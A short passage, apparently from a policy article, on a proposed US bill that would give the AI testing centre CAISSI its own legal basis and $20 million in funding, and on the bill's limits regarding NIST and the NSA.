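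Congress could restore a second chain by giving CAISSI its own legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, but it would not require the NSA to respond to CAISSI's testers.
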